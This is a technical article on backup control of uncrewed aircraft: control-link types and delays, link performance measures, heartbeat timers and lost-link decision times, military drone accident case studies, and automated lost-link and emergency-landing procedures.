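# Backup control of autonomous aircraft from the ground: lost links, takeover authority and conflicting commands

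## The parts of an uncrewed aircraft system and who can command it

An uncrewed aircraft flies with no pilot on board. It may be a camera drone that fits in a rucksack or a large military aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which American crews fly from another continent. The aircraft is one part of a system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, lists the other parts in its *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017): a remote pilot station, a command and control link, and whatever else the approved design needs. The remote pilot station, or ground station, can be a hand-held controller or a room of networked consoles, and a ship or another aircraft can carry one. The command and control link, or control link, is the data connection between the ground station and the aircraft.

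A long flight may use several ground stations, some of them in different countries, but under ICAO's concept only one of them controls the aircraft at any moment. Backups make that rule harder to keep. A backup station, link or piece of software helps only if it can do the work of the part that failed, so this section first describes what each part does.

### From a command to a control surface

Suppose a drone is inspecting a pipeline and the person at the ground station wants another look at one valve. She marks the valve on a map, and the ground station's software sends the request to the aircraft as a short digital message over the control link. On board, the autonomous controller (the software that decides where the aircraft goes) works out a route to the valve and passes it to the autopilot, the computer that keeps the aircraft stable and follows a commanded path. The autopilot compares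 the aircraft's position and orientation with the route and corrects any difference. It does this by moving the control surfaces (hinged panels on the wings and tail) on an aeroplane, or by changing the motor speeds on a multirotor, a small helicopter with several propellers.

*The MRS UAV System* (Baca, Petrlik and colleagues, 2020) describes a research multirotor that shows these steps in finer detail. Its mission software issues a trajectory, a sequence of positions and headings with a time attached to each. A tracker turns the trajectory into a smooth path that the aircraft can physically fly, and issues a new target 100 times a second. A feedback controller compares each target with the aircraft's estimated state, then calculates how fast the body should rotate and how hard the propellers should push. It sends these commands to the embedded flight controller, a small separate computer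 that drives the motors.

Status data flow the other way. An estimator combines readings from satellite positioning, cameras and other sensors into one estimate of position, velocity and orientation. The tracker and the feedback controller use that estimate immediately. If the aircraft has a ground station, the control link also carries a summary down to the person's screen.

An uncrewed aircraft system has two control loops, which run at very different speeds. The onboard loop runs every hundredth of a second. A multirotor needs it because, as Baca and colleagues point out, the aircraft is inherently unstable and needs continuous correction to stay in the air. The ground loop sends data down the link to a person, who reads it and sends commands back up by hand. This loop can be slow, and can even break for a while, provided the aircraft's stability does not depend on it.

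If the main computer in the same research system malfunctions, a person with a remote controller can fly the aircraft through the embedded flight controller. This backup works because its commands enter the chain below the main computer. The person must then do the work of all the bypassed software, including the planning and much of the tracking.

### Steering, supervising and leaving alone

A remote pilot who steers by hand is always in the control loop. Each movement of the stick becomes a demand for bank, climb or speed, and the pilot watches the result before making the next one. A supervisor sends far fewer messages, since the autonomous controller makes and carries out the plan while the supervisor approves, changes or cancels it. A half-second delay can ruin a hand-flown landing, but it hardly matters when a supervisor tells the aircraft to skip its next stop.

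American regulators expect supervision to become the normal arrangement for small commercial drones. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule called Part 108 for flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that "flight coordinators" at certificated operators would oversee the aircraft and intervene when safety requires it, without needing a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that the pilot's role has shrunk as autonomy has grown and will keep shrinking. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. If the final rule keeps this feature, backup designers will have to allow for coordinators who have never learned to fly. These coordinators can order an aircraft to hold,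 return or land, but designers should not count on them to steer it to the ground.

In the remaining arrangement, the aircraft flies with nobody attending. People use the word "autonomous" inconsistently here. In ICAO's 2017 usage, an autonomous aircraft does not permit a pilot to intervene. Many drones that people call autonomous do permit it, so they belong with the supervised aircraft. ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms* describes autonomous aircraft more loosely, as "pre-programmed" to fly without intervention. An aircraft can also change from one arrangement to another during a flight, sometimes without its operator intending it. For example, a supervised aircraft is flying unattended once its link fails.

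### Radio line of sight and visual line of sight

In a visual line-of-sight operation, the remote pilot or an observer keeps the aircraft in direct, unaided view. Radio line of sight means that the transmitter and the receiver are within each other's coverage. A flight often has one without the other. A large drone 100 km from its antenna can be in radio line of sight though nobody on the ground can see it, and a person can watch a drone 200 metres away while its commands travel through a satellite. A flight "beyond visual line of sight" may therefore use any kind of link.

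The curve of the Earth limits the reach of direct radio. For an antenna at ground level and an aircraft at height *h*, the horizon is roughly √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. A drone at 120 metres drops below the horizon at about 39 km, and an aircraft at 6,000 metres at about 276 km. The atmosphere bends radio waves, which extends these distances a little, but hills, buildings and weak transmitters usually shorten them by much more.

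Beyond the range of direct radio, a satellite or ground network has to relay the signal. ICAO classifies every satellite link as beyond radio line of sight, but it classifies a ground network as within line of sight if the network is about as fast as direct radio. For planning backups, it makes more sense to count mobile networks as beyond line of sight too, because, like satellites, they depend on equipment that the operator doesn't own and can't repair.

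Such a link is a chain of connections. The *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025), from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes a typical one: a radio connection to a mast or satellite, a core network that manages the traffic, and then either a dedicated line or the internet, with one or more service providers, to the ground station. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also notes that a control link may have many components in series or in parallel.

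Three components in series, each working 99.9% of the time and failing independently, form a chain that works 0.999³, or about 99.7%, of the time. Two independent links in parallel, each working 99% of the time, are both down 0.01², or 0.01%, of the time, so at least one works 99.99% of the time. But if both links reach the ground station through a single router or internet provider that works 99.9% of the time, the pair can work at most 99.9% of the time.

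### Reach, delay and weak points

In the table, the strengths and weaknesses come mainly from the CAA. The delays for mobile and low-orbit links come from flight tests reported in *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026). The other delays follow from distance and the speed of light.

| Link | Reach | Round-trip delay | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
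| Direct radio | At most to the radio horizon; far less for low-power sets | Under 2 ms from distance, plus equipment | Terrain; interference, above all in shared bands |
| Mobile network | Wherever masts cover the air, up to about 120 m above ground | About 80% of readings under 150 ms | Rural gaps; frequent switching between masts; attacks through the internet |
| Low-orbit satellite | Wide, given an open view of the sky | 95% of readings under 50 ms | Heavy rain; antenna pointing; size, weight and power of the terminal |
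| Geostationary satellite | Most of the globe outside the polar regions | At least 477 ms from distance | Delay |

Chintareddy and colleagues carried a 4G modem and a Starlink satellite terminal on uncrewed aircraft over rural land and, on two flights, compared both links at the same times and places. The mobile signal grew 15 to 20 decibels stronger as the aircraft climbed, but the modem switched between cells three to four times as often, about every 8.5 seconds. It could detect 12 cells at height, compared with 7 near the ground, and small fluctuations repeatedly made a different one appear better. (Telephone engineers also call this switch a "handover", but it is unrelated to passing control between ground stations.) Slightly more than half of all the switches shortened the delay, but the worst lengthened it by 275 ms.

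Starlink had a shorter delay, but the evidence is limited. When the terminal was on the ground and tilted 60 degrees to the south, the delay rose above 800 ms and throughput fell almost to zero. Normal banking in flight had no such effect. However, *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports instability even with the antenna stationary on the ground, and adds that the aircraft's movement may misalign the antenna. Since Chintareddy and colleagues had little more than an hour of Starlink flight data, 50 ms is better treated as a figure for good conditions than as a guaranteed one.

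By their counts, the mobile link delivered 99.44% of packets and Starlink 99.31%. Starlink lost 25 of 3,627 packets, and the effect depends on how those losses were spread. Scattered losses are harmless to a supervised aircraft, but 25 in a row could be an outage. How long an outage must last before the link counts as lost is a separate design decision.

For a geostationary satellite, the delay has a floor that no equipment can lower. The satellite circles the equator once a day and so appears fixed in the sky, which is convenient for antennas, but only an orbit 35,786 km up has that period. A command has to climb to the satellite and come down again. At 299,792 km per second this takes

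2 × 35,786 / 299,792 ≈ 0.239 seconds.

The reply takes just as long, so the round trip is about 0.477 seconds at best, when the aircraft and the ground station are both directly beneath the satellite. At the edge of the satellite's view, each leg is 41,756 km long, and the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, gives a round trip of at least 0.558 seconds. Coding, routing and video compression add further delay.

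The same calculation for a Starlink satellite 550 km overhead gives a round trip of less than 8 ms, so most of the delay a user measures when the satellite is overhead comes from equipment and ground networks, which engineers can improve. A low-orbit satellite on the horizon is farther away, and RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2018) gives up to about 20 ms for the signal to reach it.

### Why one aircraft had two crews

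A pilot landing an aircraft by hand over a geostationary link sees a picture that is about a quarter of a second old, and each correction takes about another quarter of a second to arrive. At 50 metres a second, the aircraft travels 24 metres during those two delays, not counting the pilot's reaction time. A pilot who sees no response may also push the stick further, and then both corrections take effect.

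The US Air Force dealt with this by dividing each flight between two crews. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* describes one sortie of a Predator or Reaper. A launch-and-recovery crew near the runway uses a direct radio link for take-off, powers up the aircraft's satellite terminal, climbs, and passes control to a mission crew in the United States. The mission crew flies the task over the satellite link, brings the aircraft back, and returns control to the local crew for landing. A Predator pilot told AFCENT, the American air command in the Middle East, that the delay was "not optimal" for take-off and recovery. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, one officer gave a much larger figure for the delay, six seconds, with the local crew flying the aircraft within 25 miles of the base. The distance the signal travels accounts for less than a tenth of that. If the figure is right,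 processing and relays on the ground must have caused the rest, but a single remark is a weak basis for any calculation.

The local crew is expensive because it needs its own consoles, antennas and transport aircraft, often close to the fighting. Munguia's *SLR* describes a replacement in which the aircraft takes off and lands on autopilot while the distant crew supervises by satellite. This method is already used in operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts First of Its Kind Combat Refuel of CENTCOM Drone* reports that a crew in Florida controlled a Reaper on the ground in Southwest Asia while another aircraft refuelled it, and SatNews (2024) reported that an all-Marine crew had launched and recovered an aircraft by satellite.

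This became possible because the time-critical control loop moved on board and the crew went from steering to supervising. The satellite delay is no shorter. Munguia writes that crews can still intervene "immediately", but over a geostationary link their commands reach the aircraft only after the delay. She adds that most Reaper crews have never launched or landed the aircraft, and the Air Force plans to end manual take-offs and landings. Once it does, no practised local pilot with a fast link will be available to take over if an automatic landing goes wrong.

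### Four failures and their backups

**The link fails.** The person, the ground station and the aircraft all work, but no signals pass between the ground station and the aircraft. The remedy is another link by a different route, since a second ground station on the same failed network would not help. If there is no other link, the aircraft has to be programmed to behave sensibly on its own.

**The ground station fails.** It may lose power, or its computer may crash. The aircraft may be unable to distinguish this from a broken link, because commands stop in both cases, but the two failures need different remedies. A spare radio on the aircraft won't help if it connects to the same failed station, whereas a second station elsewhere may be able to use the original link, which still works.

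**The autonomous controller stops sending commands.** The autopilot may keep the aircraft level, but it gets no new path to follow. If the control link bypasses the failed software, a person can command the autopilot directly. A simple timer can detect the missing commands. Some autonomous controllers run on the ground, and when one of those stops, the aircraft likewise detects only that commands are missing.

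**The autonomous controller keeps sending commands, but they are wrong.** Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analysed a planned test flight in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. They sorted unsafe commands into four types: a necessary command is never sent, a command is sent when it should not be, a command is sent too early or too late, or a command lasts too long or too short a time. A timer that checks whether messages are still arriving can detect only the first type. For the others, a person or an on-board monitor has to check the commands themselves or the resulting flight. The backup must then block the bad commands as well as supply good ones, or the autopilot will receive both.

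## When a control link counts as lost

Control links often drop out for about a second, for example when the aircraft banks and a wing blocks the antenna, or when a modem switches masts. An aircraft that abandoned its flight at every gap would rarely complete one, but if it waited too long, it would fly on with nobody able to correct it. Standards therefore count a gap as a lost link only when it lasts longer than a time limit.

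### Interruption, degradation and loss

ICAO adopted its first international standards for control links on 1 March 2021 and gave states until October 2026 to report whether they comply, according to its *Adoption of the first edition of Volume VI to Annex 10* (2021). The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Part 10F Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2024), a national rule with the same title as Volume VI, defines an interruption as any temporary situation in which the link is unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or too prone to errors, and which has not yet outlasted the "lost C2 Link decision time". After that time the link is lost. Whether a link counts as lost therefore depends on the chosen time limit as well as the outage itself. For example, a four-second gap that counts as an interruption under a five-second limit would be a loss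 under a three-second one.

A degraded link still carries messages, but less well than the flight requires. The Sierra Leonean rule distinguishes a coverage area, where the aircraft can receive the link, from a smaller service area inside it, where the link performs as well as the operation needs. An aircraft between the two boundaries has a degraded link. If the delay remains excessive for longer than the decision time, the link counts as lost even though messages are still arriving.

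American usage is looser. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) applies "lost link" to an interruption or loss of the link, and to any case in which the pilot cannot control the aircraft and it therefore carries out a planned manoeuvre. Two operators with identical radios could report very different numbers of lost links under different definitions.

### Measuring a link's performance

A decision time makes sense only in relation to how the link normally performs. In its 2025 consultation, the CAA proposed adopting a set of measures that JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, published in 2016. The measures describe transactions, which are complete exchanges such as an order to climb and the aircraft's acknowledgement.

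**Transaction time** has two values. The nominal time is the time within which 95% of transactions should finish. The **expiration time** is the longest the sender should wait before turning to another procedure.

**Availability** is the probability that a transaction can start when someone needs it.

**Continuity** is the probability that a transaction finishes in time, given that the link was available at the start.

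**Integrity** is the probability that a completed transaction contains an undetected error, so a smaller figure is better. A damaged message that the receiver detects and rejects causes a delay, but if the aircraft accepts 1,000 metres in place of 100, that is an integrity failure, which no timer will detect.

Continuity assumes an available link, so the probability that a command gets through in time is availability multiplied by continuity. With an availability of 0.999 and a continuity of 0.99, this is 0.989. Out of 1,000 commands, about one cannot start and about ten start but finish late.

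The required figures depend on the flight. In the CAA's invented examples, a crop-monitoring drone within 500 metres of its pilot needs a delay of no more than 100 ms, while a drone carrying medical supplies between Scottish hospitals 40 km apart is allowed up to 500 ms but needs two links. The CAA added that a fuller analysis of the crop drone might also cover how the system detects a lost link and tells the pilot.

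The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link Policy Concept* (2026) reports on a consultation that closed in January 2026 and had twelve respondents. They supported the JARUS measures as a baseline but opposed making them a rigid certification scheme. The most detailed criticism was that JARUS had drawn heavily on the needs of air traffic control communications and assumed specialised link providers that do not exist. The performance of a public mobile network varies with the number of other users, so an operator may be unable to prove in advance that it will meet a fixed figure along a given route. Another respondent argued that no single link needs guaranteed performance if the whole system, including its spare links and its behaviour after a loss, can cope.

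The regulator largely accepted this. It will keep the JARUS measures as a framework and apply them in proportion to the operation's risk and the aircraft's capabilities. It also planned a separate consultation on lost links for later in 2026. The respondents have a good case, since an aircraft that can fly safely on its own for ten minutes depends less on its link than one that a pilot steers by hand. But a system-level argument still needs evidence about the links, in particular how long outages last, which none of the JARUS measures records directly.

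### Heartbeats and timers

When a control link goes silent, the link may have failed or the supervisor may have no changes to make. To tell the two apart, designers use a heartbeat, a short message that each side sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing else to send. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the receiving side. If the timer runs out, the receiver treats the link as lost.

Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, specified a monitor of this kind for ArduCopter, open-source flight software for multirotors. The ground station and the aircraft exchange heartbeats through MAVLink, a message protocol that does not guarantee delivery, so one missing heartbeat proves little. The monitor runs ten times a second and works as follows:

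1. After three seconds without a heartbeat, it declares communication lost.
2. The aircraft goes to a preset holding point and tries for five seconds to re-establish the connection.
3. If that fails, it returns to its launch site and ends the mission.
4. If the connection comes back, the aircraft resumes the mission and adds one to a count of losses. When the count reaches three, it goes home anyway, because the link has proved unreliable.

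The count deals with a link that keeps failing and recovering, which a timer alone would treat as unrelated events. In this design, lost communication has the lowest priority of six emergencies, below a low battery, lost satellite positioning and a breach of the permitted flying area. That order suits an aircraft that can fly its mission without help.

Requiring several missed heartbeats in a row filters out most scattered packet losses. Suppose the ground station sent one heartbeat a second and each had an independent 0.69% chance of being lost, the packet loss rate on the Starlink flights described earlier. The probability of losing any given three heartbeats in a row would be 0.0069³, about 3 in 10 million, or roughly one false alarm in 850 flight hours. If a three-second timer runs out much more often than that, the losses are coming in bursts.

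The timer starts at the last heartbeat received, and the link may fail at any moment before the next one. With one heartbeat a second and a three-second timeout, the link is declared lost two to three seconds after it fails. A heartbeat also tests only the equipment and software it passes through. If a separate program sends the heartbeats, they may continue after the pilot's console has frozen.

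### Choosing the time limit

Suppose a link suffers ten interruptions an hour, at random moments, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two seconds. The share of interruptions longer than *T* seconds is e^(−*T*/2), so a timer set to *T* seconds declares 10 × e^(−*T*/2) losses an hour. The distances below are for an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second.

| Timer | Losses declared per hour | Distance flown before declaration |
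|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.1 | 50 m |
| 3 seconds | 2.2 | 150 m |
| 5 seconds | 0.82 | 250 m |
| 10 seconds | 0.07 | 500 m |

Lengthening the timer from three seconds to ten cuts declared losses from about one every 27 minutes to one every 15 hours. But in a real loss, the aircraft then flies 500 metres uncommanded before it begins to respond. That trade-off may be worthwhile over empty moorland but would not be half a kilometre from an airport boundary, so the same aircraft may need different limits on different parts of its route.

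On this link, the DesCert rules would end about one in six half-hour flights early. This assumes that the five-second attempt to reconnect begins as soon as the monitor declares the loss, in which case a mission ends after any gap of more than eight seconds or after three shorter losses.

The result depends heavily on the exponential assumption. Ten gaps averaging two seconds add up to 20 seconds an hour, an availability of 99.44%. If nine of the ten gaps instead average one second and the tenth, perhaps behind a hill, averages 11 seconds, the mean and the availability stay the same, but the ten-second timer declares 0.4 losses an hour, six times as many. An operator who knows only the availability can't tell these two links apart. The CAA intends to ask for logs of link performance, and a log that recorded the length of every gap would let the operator use data to set the timer.

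### When only one direction fails

The FAA's glossary divides the control link into an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries the aircraft's status to the pilot. Either can fail alone. If only the downlink fails, the pilot's screen indicates a lost link, but the ground station's heartbeats still reach the aircraft and restart its timer. The aircraft therefore doesn't detect a lost link and continues to carry out the pilot's commands.

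A Predator crashed in this way on 8 March 2016, during a combat support mission in the Middle East. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes a ground station with two consoles, one for the pilot and one for the sensor operator. At about 14:54 a software fault froze the pilot's console, and the link failed in both directions at the same moment. The crew turned to the lost-link checklist, but they could not complete its first step, switching off the uplink, because the console was frozen. They then followed the checklist for a frozen console and, at about 15:06, moved control to the sensor operator's console.

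The whole link worked for five to seven seconds, and the display showed the aircraft flying south on its emergency mission, the route home it follows when it has no link. Then the display stopped updating. The satellite station had cut the uplink, and an instructor in the room asked the station to restore it. The uplink returned but the downlink did not. In its analysis, the manufacturer blamed incorrect encryption keys at the second console, but the board found no other evidence for this.

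The aircraft had turned back to the northwest, the heading the crew had last commanded, and was following the settings of the new console, though the crew believed it was still flying itself home. The lever that now controlled the throttle had been the camera's zoom control, and it was all the way back, in the idle position. With the engine at idle and an automatic mode holding the airspeed, the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending. It probably hit the ground at about 15:21, a quarter of an hour after the crew had changed consoles. A badly set lever after a console lock-up had also brought down a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006.

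The board found that the crew had no reasonable way to tell that the uplink was working. It also criticised the checklists, which gave no guidance for handling the two emergencies together, and the confusion over who was in charge. The pilot, who had 74 hours on the aircraft, thought the instructor had taken over, while the instructor thought he was only helping. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Accident Investigation Released* summarises the cause as "a lost datalink" and the crew's mistaken belief about the control settings. That summary omits the fact that the uplink still worked. A complete loss would have left the aircraft on its emergency route.

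The crew would have been safer if they had stopped transmitting, because losing the uplink would have made the aircraft resume its emergency mission. A ground station could automatically stop sending heartbeats whenever it stopped receiving the aircraft's. The aircraft could then detect the failure even if only the downlink had been lost. The drawback is losing an uplink that may still be useful, for example to a pilot who can see the aircraft from the runway.

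During a hand-flown take-off there may be no time for any of this. On 13 June 2021 an MQ-9A was on its take-off run at a base in the same region when its ground station lost the downlink. The pilot had just corrected a drift to the left. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, reports that the drift continued uncorrected after the loss and that the aircraft crashed before it left the ground. For illustration, an aircraft that starts on the centreline, rolling at 40 metres a second and pointing five degrees to one side, moves sideways at about 3.5 metres a second and leaves a runway 45 metres wide in just over six seconds. A three-second timer would use up nearly half of that time before any automatic response began.

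Losing the uplink is just as serious at that speed. An MQ-9A lost its uplink after landing in Kuwait on 24 September 2020 and turned uncontrollably off the runway. Another crew had tried to launch a different aircraft on the same frequency, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*.

A restored link can also be dangerous. In August 2023, after an attempted manual landing, an MQ-9's lost-link software accelerated the aircraft along the runway and lifted it off. The U.S. Air Force found that the uplink came back six seconds later and control passed automatically to the pilot's console, where the throttle was still at idle. The aircraft stalled within four seconds and hit the runway. Designers therefore need a rule for accepting a restored link as well as one for declaring a loss. They might return control to the console only after the link has held for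 several seconds and the console's levers match the aircraft's current settings.

### Links fail when the aircraft is in trouble

Designers often count on the ground crew as the backup for a fault on board, but this works only if the link survives the fault. The loss of an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, shows how onboard systems and the link can both fail within half a minute. On 21 June 2017 the aircraft was on a ferry flight over California. One ground station controlled it, while a second, whose crew was due to take over later, monitored the flight. Following standard procedure, the pilot had switched off two of the aircraft's four navigation units after take-off.

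The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs what happened next, with approximate times:

| Time from first false reading | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The navigation unit in charge falsely indicates that the left wing is dropping |
| 3 seconds | The aircraft rolls right to correct the false reading |
| 5.5 seconds | It has rolled about 152 degrees and is nearly upside down |
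| 17 seconds | It regains control of its roll, but its speed is still rising |
| 23.5 seconds | Its speed reaches the limit of its instruments |
| Soon afterwards | Both ground stations lose their links |
| 34 seconds | The structure probably fails |

One last packet of data reached the ground stations after the links first failed, showing the aircraft in an unusual attitude and descending at the maximum rate. The second ground station was ready and staffed but could not help because its link failed along with the first. A likely reason is that the aircraft's violent movements turned its antennas away from the satellites, with the same effect as the steep tilt in the Starlink ground test described earlier.

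The sequence was similar when a Predator was lost in June 2014. The U.S. Air Force found that a control surface on its right wing had locked in the down position and rolled the aircraft to 60 degrees, too steep for controlled flight. The crew's data froze within about three seconds of that point, and the warning of a lost satellite link came five seconds later.

In other accidents, a single fault affected both the aircraft and the link. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* records that a Predator suffered an electrical short circuit and lost its satellite downlink on 1 March 2015. On 7 January 2016, another Predator's flight computer reset. The reset cut the uplink and left the aircraft following a corrupted emergency mission, which gradually led it down into the ground. The emergency mission was meant to be the backup for a lost link, but it depended on the same computer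 as the link, and the U.S. Air Force attributed both problems to the same fault in that computer.

These accidents show what goes wrong when a safety calculation treats the aircraft and its link as independent. Suppose an aircraft has an emergency that needs help from the ground once in 10,000 flight hours, and its link is down for 20 seconds an hour, or 0.56% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

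0.0001 × 0.0056 ≈ 0.00000056 per hour,

or one unaided emergency in 1.8 million hours. But the correct second factor is the probability that the link is down *given that the aircraft is in an emergency*. If the link fails in half of all emergencies, the result is

0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 per hour,

or one in 20,000 hours, which is 90 times worse. Improving the link's everyday availability to 99.99% would hardly change this figure. Nor would a second satellite link, if the same roll pointed both antennas at the ground.

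The figure of one half is only an illustration, and accident reports can't supply the true figure. Boards investigate crashes, so their reports leave out the emergencies in which the link held and the crew saved the aircraft. A fair estimate would need records of every emergency.

The link's true availability must also differ from one kind of emergency to another. When an autonomous controller picks a poor route, the aircraft stays level with its antennas pointing the right way, so the link's everyday availability is a reasonable guide. When the aircraft rolls out of control or loses electrical power, the designer should assume that the link will fail too, and put the means of recovery on board.

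## What the aircraft does alone after losing its link

When the timer runs out, the aircraft starts its lost-link procedure, which its operator programmed before or during the flight. The operator had to choose that procedure without knowing where the link would fail or what the weather and traffic would be like at the time. One procedure rarely suits a whole route, so operators may need to program different ones for different stretches.

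### The options

A procedure may use one of these manoeuvres or several in turn. For example, an aircraft might circle for two minutes and then fly home.

| Option | Safest when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the planned flight | The aircraft can land itself, and controllers already expect it on that route | Conditions at the destination may have changed |
| Hover or circle | The outage will probably be short and the air around is clear | It uses up fuel or battery |
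| Climb | Terrain or the horizon blocks a direct radio link, and the air above is empty | The aircraft may enter another aircraft's height |
| Return | The way home is clear and within range | The aircraft may have to fly against the flow of traffic |
| Divert | A prepared alternative is nearer or quieter | Traffic there may not expect it |
| Land nearby | The aircraft can still steer but can't reach an airfield or base | People and roads below |
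| End the flight | No safe landing is possible and the ground below is empty | The aircraft can no longer choose where it comes down |

An aircraft that has lost its link can climb to try to restore it. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) discusses a design by Usach and Vila in which the aircraft either climbs or flies back to the last waypoint where the link worked. Climbing from 120 metres to 480 metres doubles a drone's geometric horizon from about 39 km to 78 km, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of height. The radio horizon is somewhat farther away at both heights, but it also doubles. Neither manoeuvre will help if the ground station has lost power, and the attempt needs a time limit because the aircraft can't distinguish this failure from a link it could restore.

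Returning home is a common choice for small drones, but it depends on the wind. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres a second through the air, with a wind of 5 metres a second behind it on the way out. It covers the ground at 20 metres a second outbound and only 10 on the way back. If the battery lasts 25 minutes and the operator keeps five in reserve, the greatest distance *d* from which it can return satisfies

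*d*/20 + *d*/10 = 1,200 seconds,

which gives 8,000 metres. If the drone first hovers for two minutes in case the link comes back, and hovering drains the battery as fast as cruising, the limit falls to 7,200 metres. Beyond that distance, an order to return home uses up the reserve, and it may be safer to carry on to the destination.

Whether an aircraft can acceptably end its flight depends on what lies below. Nagarajan and his co-authors describe a planned delivery service to an offshore wind farm, where a drone in trouble would return home or, as a last resort, crash deliberately into the sea. They rule out a deliberate crash for drones carrying aid into a disaster area, because perhaps nobody knows which ground is empty.

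### From hovering to a parachute

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, set out an order of decisions for a drone that would carry defibrillators across a city. It weighs 7 kg, measures about a metre across and flies at around 120 metres. Its on-board monitoring would choose between four responses:

1. If an outside service is unavailable for a short time, the drone hovers.
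2. If communication has failed permanently, or a fault on board still leaves the drone able to navigate, it returns to base.
3. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its path, it selects a safe area and lands there. The main example is a drone that has lost both its position fix and its communications.
4. If it can neither continue nor land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

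The choice depends on what the drone can still do. A failed link alone never takes it past the second step, so it should not come down in a street for that reason. The hover in the first step needs a time limit, because the drone has no way to detect at the start of an outage whether the loss is temporary or permanent. The battery calculation above gives the maximum for that limit.

The third and fourth steps put people on the ground at risk. Falling freely from 120 metres, the drone would hit the ground at about 48.5 metres a second with 8.2 kilojoules of energy. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (several deaths), Guerin and colleagues rated hitting a person 4 and causing a road accident 5. A parachute lowers the rating for hitting a person to 2 but leaves the rating for a road accident unchanged, since even a slow descent onto a busy road can cause a fatal crash.

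They therefore require the landing system to avoid roads, with a margin for parachute drift. A parachute that descends at 5 metres a second from 120 metres takes 24 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 metres a second carries it 192 metres in that time. Few places in a city centre are that far from a road, which is a good reason to prefer a powered landing while the drone can still make one.

To find a landing site, the drone has to examine the ground as it is at that moment. One prototype uses a neural network to label what the camera sees and a monitor to check the labels for errors. The monitor seemed to catch errors effectively, but the results were preliminary and qualitative, so they don't give operators a failure rate they can rely on.

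### Fixed procedures and landings planned in flight

Nobody else can know in advance which landing site a drone will choose from a camera image. This is a serious problem among airliners, because air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by predicting where each will be several minutes ahead. It may not matter in a low-level corridor reserved for one drone.

George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012) reported that manufacturers and operators used different lost-link procedures, which made the aircraft less predictable for controllers. RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards, has since published common guidance, DO-400. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*, the guidance covers every phase of flight from taxiing to the roll after landing and resembles the existing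 procedures for aircraft whose voice radio fails.

Martin Koschel of Reliable Robotics, who served on the working group, said its members started from the principle that predictability is critical to safe aviation. Until then, the FAA had written procedures for each type of aircraft into lengthy waivers. Koschel argued that a common standard would let other pilots and controllers be confident of an aircraft's behaviour without knowing its type or operator. When Unmanned Airspace reported this, the FAA had not yet formally considered DO-400, which it must do before the document can become official guidance.

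A fixed procedure is predictable only to people who know it has started. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that other airspace users may not know the link has failed, so a climb that the designers consider predictable may surprise them. In the United States, this problem is partly addressed through the transponder, a radio that answers radar with a four-digit code. When the link fails, some aircraft automatically switch to code 7400, which means "lost link". The code alerts controllers but does not show them where the aircraft will go next.

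A route fixed before take-off may no longer be the safest one, which is the argument for letting the aircraft adapt. In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) developed software that plans an emergency landing during the flight. They divided the airspace around Washington, D.C., into a grid of 9,000 cells and counted the traffic that passed through each during part of one day. They then added helicopter routes, no-fly zones and the population below. The planner ranks six airports by wind, runway and how easily the aircraft can reach them, with a penalty for military and commercial airports. It then searches for a path that reaches the best one while spending little time in busy airspace or over densely populated areas.

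They tested the new planner on 1,000 simulated engine failures in a Cessna 182, a light aeroplane, and compared its paths with the lowest-risk paths that a simpler method could build from straight lines and fixed turns. Both methods found a path in 975 cases. The new planner's path had clearly less exposure to traffic in 621 of these and clearly more in 95, with little difference in the other 259. Its average exposure was equivalent to 3.9 seconds in the busiest cell, compared with 8.1 seconds for the simpler method.

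Reducing exposure to air traffic sometimes increased exposure for people on the ground. When the planner considered both risks, one of its paths cut the traffic score from 5.6 seconds to 0.3 but raised the score for people below from 28 seconds to 148. The team also limited computing time to three seconds, roughly the time the aircraft needs to steady itself after its engine stops. Among flights to the best airport in which the two methods clearly differed, the planner found a better path in time in 62% of cases when it considered only traffic, and in 36% when it also considered people on the ground.

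An aircraft that has lost only its link is in a better position than these gliders, because it has a working engine and can spend longer planning. But the planner uses a map of past traffic, so it avoids the places where aircraft usually fly, which may not be where they are at that moment. Tekaslan and Atkins also propose sending the chosen path to controllers and nearby aircraft by data link, and in one version operators on the ground would choose between two paths. An aircraft with a failed control link would need another transmitter to send its path, and could not let operators choose for it.

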